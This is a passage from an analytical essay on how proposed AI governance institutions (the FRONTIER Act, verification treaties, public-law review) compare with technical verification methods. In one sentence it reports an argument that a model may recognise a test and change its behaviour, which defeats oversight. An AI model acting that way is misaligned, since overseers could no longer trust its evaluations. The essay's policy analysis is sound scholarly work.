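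The FRONTIER Act is the main counterexample to the claim that these institutions are less worked out than the technical measures. It sets deadlines in days for hearings and orders, and lists the findings that would lead a verifier to lose its licence, but leaves most of the technical method to later rules. Its institutional provisions are weakest on civil liberties. The bill would let a developer remove personal information from a published assessment, but it does not restrict which users' conversations a verifier may read.

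Six proposals are a very small sample, and five of them are American or have American authors. One reader assigned the ratings and no second person checked them, a weakness Rost's study shares. Without Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the number of institutional entries marked "none" would fall from seven to four. Anthropic's row relies on press accounts, so "unknown" there may only mean that journalists did not mention the point.

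### Where researchers and funders put their effort

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts problems into a grid by what regulators need to do, such as gain access to a system or verify a claim about it, and what they need to examine, including data, computing power and models. A researcher can choose one square, such as verifying a chip's location, and start work.

Legal and political research agendas exist too. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published an agenda for AI governance that covered politics and ideal institutions as well as technology. The Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI, published a legal agenda in 2021.

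Staff estimates suggest that the AI safety field also works on questions outside engineering. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work. By his estimates, the technical group had doubled from 300 in 2022, while the non-technical group had grown fivefold from 100. But "non-technical" includes campaigners and economists as well as lawyers, and the count would leave out most professors of administrative law. Many people in the technical group study how to make models safe rather than how to regulate them.

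Evidence about funding is just as incomplete. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It also invited proposals on AI governance, with law as one of six subjects. These announcements show what the funder wanted to support, but not how much money each subject received. To find out whether funders neglect courts, warrants and ratification, someone would have to go through grant records and separate grants for those subjects from grants for other policy work.

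### Five possible explanations

Technical questions may be easier to divide and test than institutional ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods, with precedents for each and an example of how a cheater might evade it. Researchers can improve one method without settling the other nine. A court is harder to study in isolation, because its rulings depend on who gathers the evidence and who may bring a case.

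Researchers can still test parts of an institution, as they did when they compared two ways of paying pollution auditors in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act has detailed rules on courts but none on verifiers' fees, although auditors' pay is easier to test than access to courts. We would expect the reverse if ease of testing explained why these institutions are less worked out than the technical measures.

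The cause may instead be a shortage of public lawyers. Four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote its draft, which is more precise about chips than about appeals. This explanation works less well for bills, because Congress employs lawyers to draft them, and Hawley and Blumenthal could have asked for a clause on appeals. A funder could test the explanation by paying for public lawyers to join randomly chosen technical teams and comparing their proposals with those of the other teams.

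Legislators may also leave out details that would lose them votes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill asks the Secretary of Energy to recommend a permanent system within 360 days. The programme it would set up would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Senators who disagree about nationalisation can still vote to have it studied.

However, the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three bills, and LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for it. Six sponsors are far from a majority, and the two lead sponsors have since disagreed about revisions. Drafting records would provide better evidence. If negotiators removed clauses on warrants or appeals to keep supporters, the coalition explanation would be convincing. If no draft ever contained such clauses, the drafters probably did not consider them important. The sponsors dropped the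 June draft's whistleblower protections before July, which fits the coalition explanation, but they may have had other reasons.

Technical researchers often believe that feasibility comes first. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that countries may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. It also warns that its methods need substantial political will, including domestic support if a country uses them for national regulation.

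Nuclear treaties show that good verification is not enough. The network built to monitor the test ban treaty has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but the treaty is still not in force. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had detailed inspection rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that Russia nevertheless suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty.

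That paper also discusses how an AI agreement should end. It cites the original START treaty of 1991, which had a 15-year term and let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. If authors have been waiting for verification to become feasible, we would expect more papers on ratification and withdrawal as the technology improves, but one paper in 2026 is not enough to show such a trend.

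The last explanation is that institutions differ by country. A limit on computing power means the same thing in the United States and China, but a right to challenge an inspector in court means much less where courts are not independent. Researchers writing for several governments may therefore avoid the subject. This cannot explain the omissions in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which was written for one country. Comparing national and international proposals by the same researchers would show how much the intended audience matters.

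The feasibility explanation fits the verification papers best, because they make that argument themselves. For the 2025 bill, a desire to hold a coalition together is a plausible explanation, but so is the bill's stated purpose of giving Congress test results before it decides how to regulate.

### Does public law already have the answers?

A public lawyer could reply that many of the missing institutions already exist. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company harmed by a federal agency's final decision can usually challenge it in court, even if the statute behind the decision does not mention courts. So a developer whose model was banned under Romney's bill could probably have sued. The FRONTIER Act covers judicial review in far more detail, but some of that detail stops courts from hearing ordinary challenges to provisional orders. Developers would have been better protected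 if the Act had not addressed those challenges at all, so a "detailed" rating does not mean that a rule is good.

Existing law also has established rules on warrants, hearings and trade secrets. The institutions may therefore be less worked out because experts on AI verification and experts on law rarely use each other's work. Scher and colleagues looked for precedents mainly in arms control when they drafted their treaty. For example, they compare their limits on training with a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Researchers could check how often papers on AI verification cite administrative law, and how often legal papers cite work on verification. If each group mostly cited itself, bringing them together might achieve more than designing institutions from scratch.

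But some questions would remain even if the two groups worked together. Public law often deals with secrecy by making someone disclose the evidence. Rost argues that this can work for a program hidden by trade secrecy but fails when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. A judge could read every document in the case and still not learn what the model would do after release, and better procedural rules cannot solve that problem without better tests.

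Even extensive public law does not guarantee that the public gets a say. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) that the EU's AI Act leaves decisions about values to technical experts. A high-risk system that meets official European standards is presumed to comply with the legal duties those standards cover, so the bodies that write them help decide what counts as adequate human oversight or acceptable risk. According to Unver, industry and technical experts dominate this work, and civil-society groups often lack the resources to take part. The criticism mainly concerns high-risk systems and voluntary codes, so it applies less to the AI Office's powers over frontier models.

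### Could governments settle institutions too early?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. A technology is easiest to control while it is new, but governments do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Early institutions can also outlast the reasons for creating them. In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission control of American nuclear technology. In 1954 it allowed private companies to run reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress did not separate those jobs until 1974, after years of complaints that the commission put growth ahead of safety. The FRONTIER Act risks a similar conflict, because the Commerce Department also promotes American business.

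Hawley and Blumenthal's bill reduces the risk of a lasting mistake by ending its programme after seven years unless Congress renews it. This makes sense for testing methods, which may soon be out of date. There is less reason to delay rules that do not depend on how AI develops, such as those that stop inspectors from having a financial interest in the companies they inspect, or stop an agency that holds a developer's weights from passing them to a rival.

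The bill is also less flexible about its threshold than about its safeguards. Only another act of Congress could change the 10²⁶ figure, although better algorithms may make it obsolete. The Department of Energy would have to start the programme within 90 days and could then demand weights from developers. Its recommendations for a permanent system would not be due for another nine months, and Congress might take years to act on them. Congress could limit the use of those weights from the first day and still wait for the test results before creating a permanent agency.
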